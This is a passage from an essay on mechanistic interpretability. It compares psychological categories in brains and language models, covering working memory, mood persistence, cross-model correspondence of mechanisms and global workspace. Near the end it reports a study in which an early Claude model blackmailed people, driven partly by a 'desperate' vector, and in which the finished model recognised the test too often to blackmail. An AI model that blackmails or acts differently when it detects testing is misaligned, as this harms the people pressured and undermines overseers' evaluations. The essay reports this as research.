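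Categories are easier to test in models than in brains because researchers can control where a model stores information. In experiments with invented biographies, Sun and colleagues put some facts in the prompt and trained others into the weights. On questions that needed a fact from each source, models did best after practice with both. This fits the idea that recall from the prompt and recall from the weights are partly separate skills, though the more varied practice might have helped for other reasons.

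Something like working memory may still exist for information that is not in the text. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to work out $3^2 - 2$ silently while writing an unrelated sentence, the lens showed 9 and then 7. The lens can show about 25 active concepts at once, while human working memory is usually estimated to hold three or four items. But many of the 25 are aspects of one idea, and later analyses suggest about six separate ideas across all the layers.

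Models also use some words in their context more easily than others. At Dehaene and Naccache's suggestion, Anthropic tested sequences in which the first word (such as "violin") determined the last (such as "river"), and varied the number of words between them. Preliminary results suggest that removing the directions found by the lens harmed the model's prediction of the last word when the gap was long, but not when the two words were adjacent. The model could still attend to "violin" in both cases, so remembering a word takes more than having it in the context.

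### Re-reading and lasting states

In the brain, loops of connected neurons can sustain a pattern of activity after its cause has gone. A transformer has no such loops within a single pass through its layers, but it can produce a similar effect by looking back at earlier text. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude texts about two people in different moods, one of them calm. When a later sentence referred to the calm person as "her", the "calm" vector became active again in the later layers. The model apparently retrieved the emotion when it was relevant, without needing to keep it active in between.

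This difference affects any category defined by how long a state lasts. Psychologists usually distinguish moods from emotions partly by their duration. A model that sounds gloomy for an hour may only be drawing on a gloomy passage near the start of its context.

Researchers can test this more directly in a model than in a person. They could let the model process the whole conversation, then block all new tokens from attending to the gloomy passage. If the gloom disappeared at once, it had depended on attention to the passage. If it continued, the tokens in between must have carried it forward. Both are possible, since Sofroniew and colleagues found that an earlier remark about a marriage going badly still affected the later layers while the model processed a neutral sentence about a party.

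The contrast with the brain is also less sharp over a whole response, because each token the model generates becomes part of its input. Dehaene and Naccache regard this as a kind of loop. If a model generates "this is hopeless", those words become part of the input for the next ones. "Mood" could then be a reasonable name for a self-reinforcing pattern in the text, even if no activation lasts.

### Shared ancestry and shared training

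Experiments on monkeys could support the division of human memory because monkeys and humans inherited a hippocampus from a common ancestor. Two separately trained language models have no such ancestor. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that even attention heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so there is no reason to expect the first head in layer 3 to do the same job in two models. He proposes five ways the mechanisms of two models might still correspond.

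- Function: they do the same job.
- Position: they occur at a similar depth.
- Development: they appear at a similar stage of training.
- Relations: they work with the same kinds of components, as induction heads depend on heads that attend to the previous token.
- Configuration: they occupy a similar region in the space of weights or activations.

Trott tested position and development for heads that attend to the previous token. He used four sizes of the Pythia model, each trained from nine random seeds. For each head, he averaged the attention that every token after the first gave to the one before it:

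$R_h = \dfrac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1)$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in a sentence and $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the attention from token $i$ to its predecessor. These heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps in all four model sizes. A single curve accounted for 95% of the variation in how the strongest head developed, but the heads' position varied considerably more.

The agreement in timing is impressive, but these models had the same training data and almost the same design, and looking at the previous word is useful to any program that predicts text. Sycophancy probably depends more on later training, which each company does differently. The partial match between parcels in Gemma and Llama models is more encouraging because Gemma and Llama come from different companies.

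A mechanism may not recur even within one model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares 32 variants of four tasks, including arithmetic and completing a sequence. Circuits found on one variant often failed on another, and they transferred fully in fewer than half of the pairs. The overlap between two circuits was a poor guide to whether they would transfer, with a median of 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions and 0.54 for pairs that worked in both. Someone who finds "the arithmetic circuit" with one style of question may need to split that category before looking for matches in another model.

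Models do have one simple form of descent, because developers make an assistant by training a base model further. Researchers can compare the two to find out when a category appeared. Gurnee and colleagues found that the base model already had the privileged set of concepts that their lens reveals, but that further training gave it the assistant's point of view. When a user reported taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, the assistant version represented "unsafe" and "dangerous" while still processing the sentence, whereas the base model at the same point represented words such as "pain" and "now".

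Unrelated systems can arrive at the same solution, as birds and bats did with wings. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that this happened with the *global workspace*, a limited set of information that many separate processes can use. Training seems to have produced something similar in Claude, although nobody designed it in. If so, the category may reflect what flexible reasoning requires, which would be a good reason to use it for both brains and models.

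Butlin and colleagues accept that Claude has some concepts that are unusually available for reasoning and report, but want more evidence that these form one system. Some might be available because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, through unrelated mechanisms. If so, researchers would need to split the term "workspace" before comparing it with the brain.

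### Models that change within months

Researchers studied H.M. for decades, but a language model can be superseded before a study of it is published. When Sofroniew and colleagues published their work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in April 2026, they already described it as a frontier model "at the time of our investigation". They ran their blackmail experiment on an early version because the finished one recognised the test too often ever to blackmail anyone. The finding that a "desperate" vector increases blackmail may still hold for later models, but researchers have to check it again on each one.

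A category defined by particular parts, such as a numbered feature or a head in layer 12, will seldom still apply when the model is replaced, but one defined by function is more likely to. An induction head, for example, is defined by what it does with repeated tokens, so researchers can look for one in any transformer. Trott thinks such token-level functions are good candidates for recurring mechanisms, partly because they don't come from abstract human constructs. Terms such as "sycophancy" and "desperation" do, and will need more testing whenever the model changes.

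Turnover among models can also help researchers. A brain-damaged patient's exact condition never recurs, but anyone with a copy of an old model's weights can run it again unchanged, which is why researchers still experiment on GPT-2. Each new model also lets them test predictions based on older ones. Trott wants researchers to learn how design choices, such as a model's size and training data, determine which mechanisms develop. They could then predict which categories should apply to a model before its release and find out within months whether they were right.
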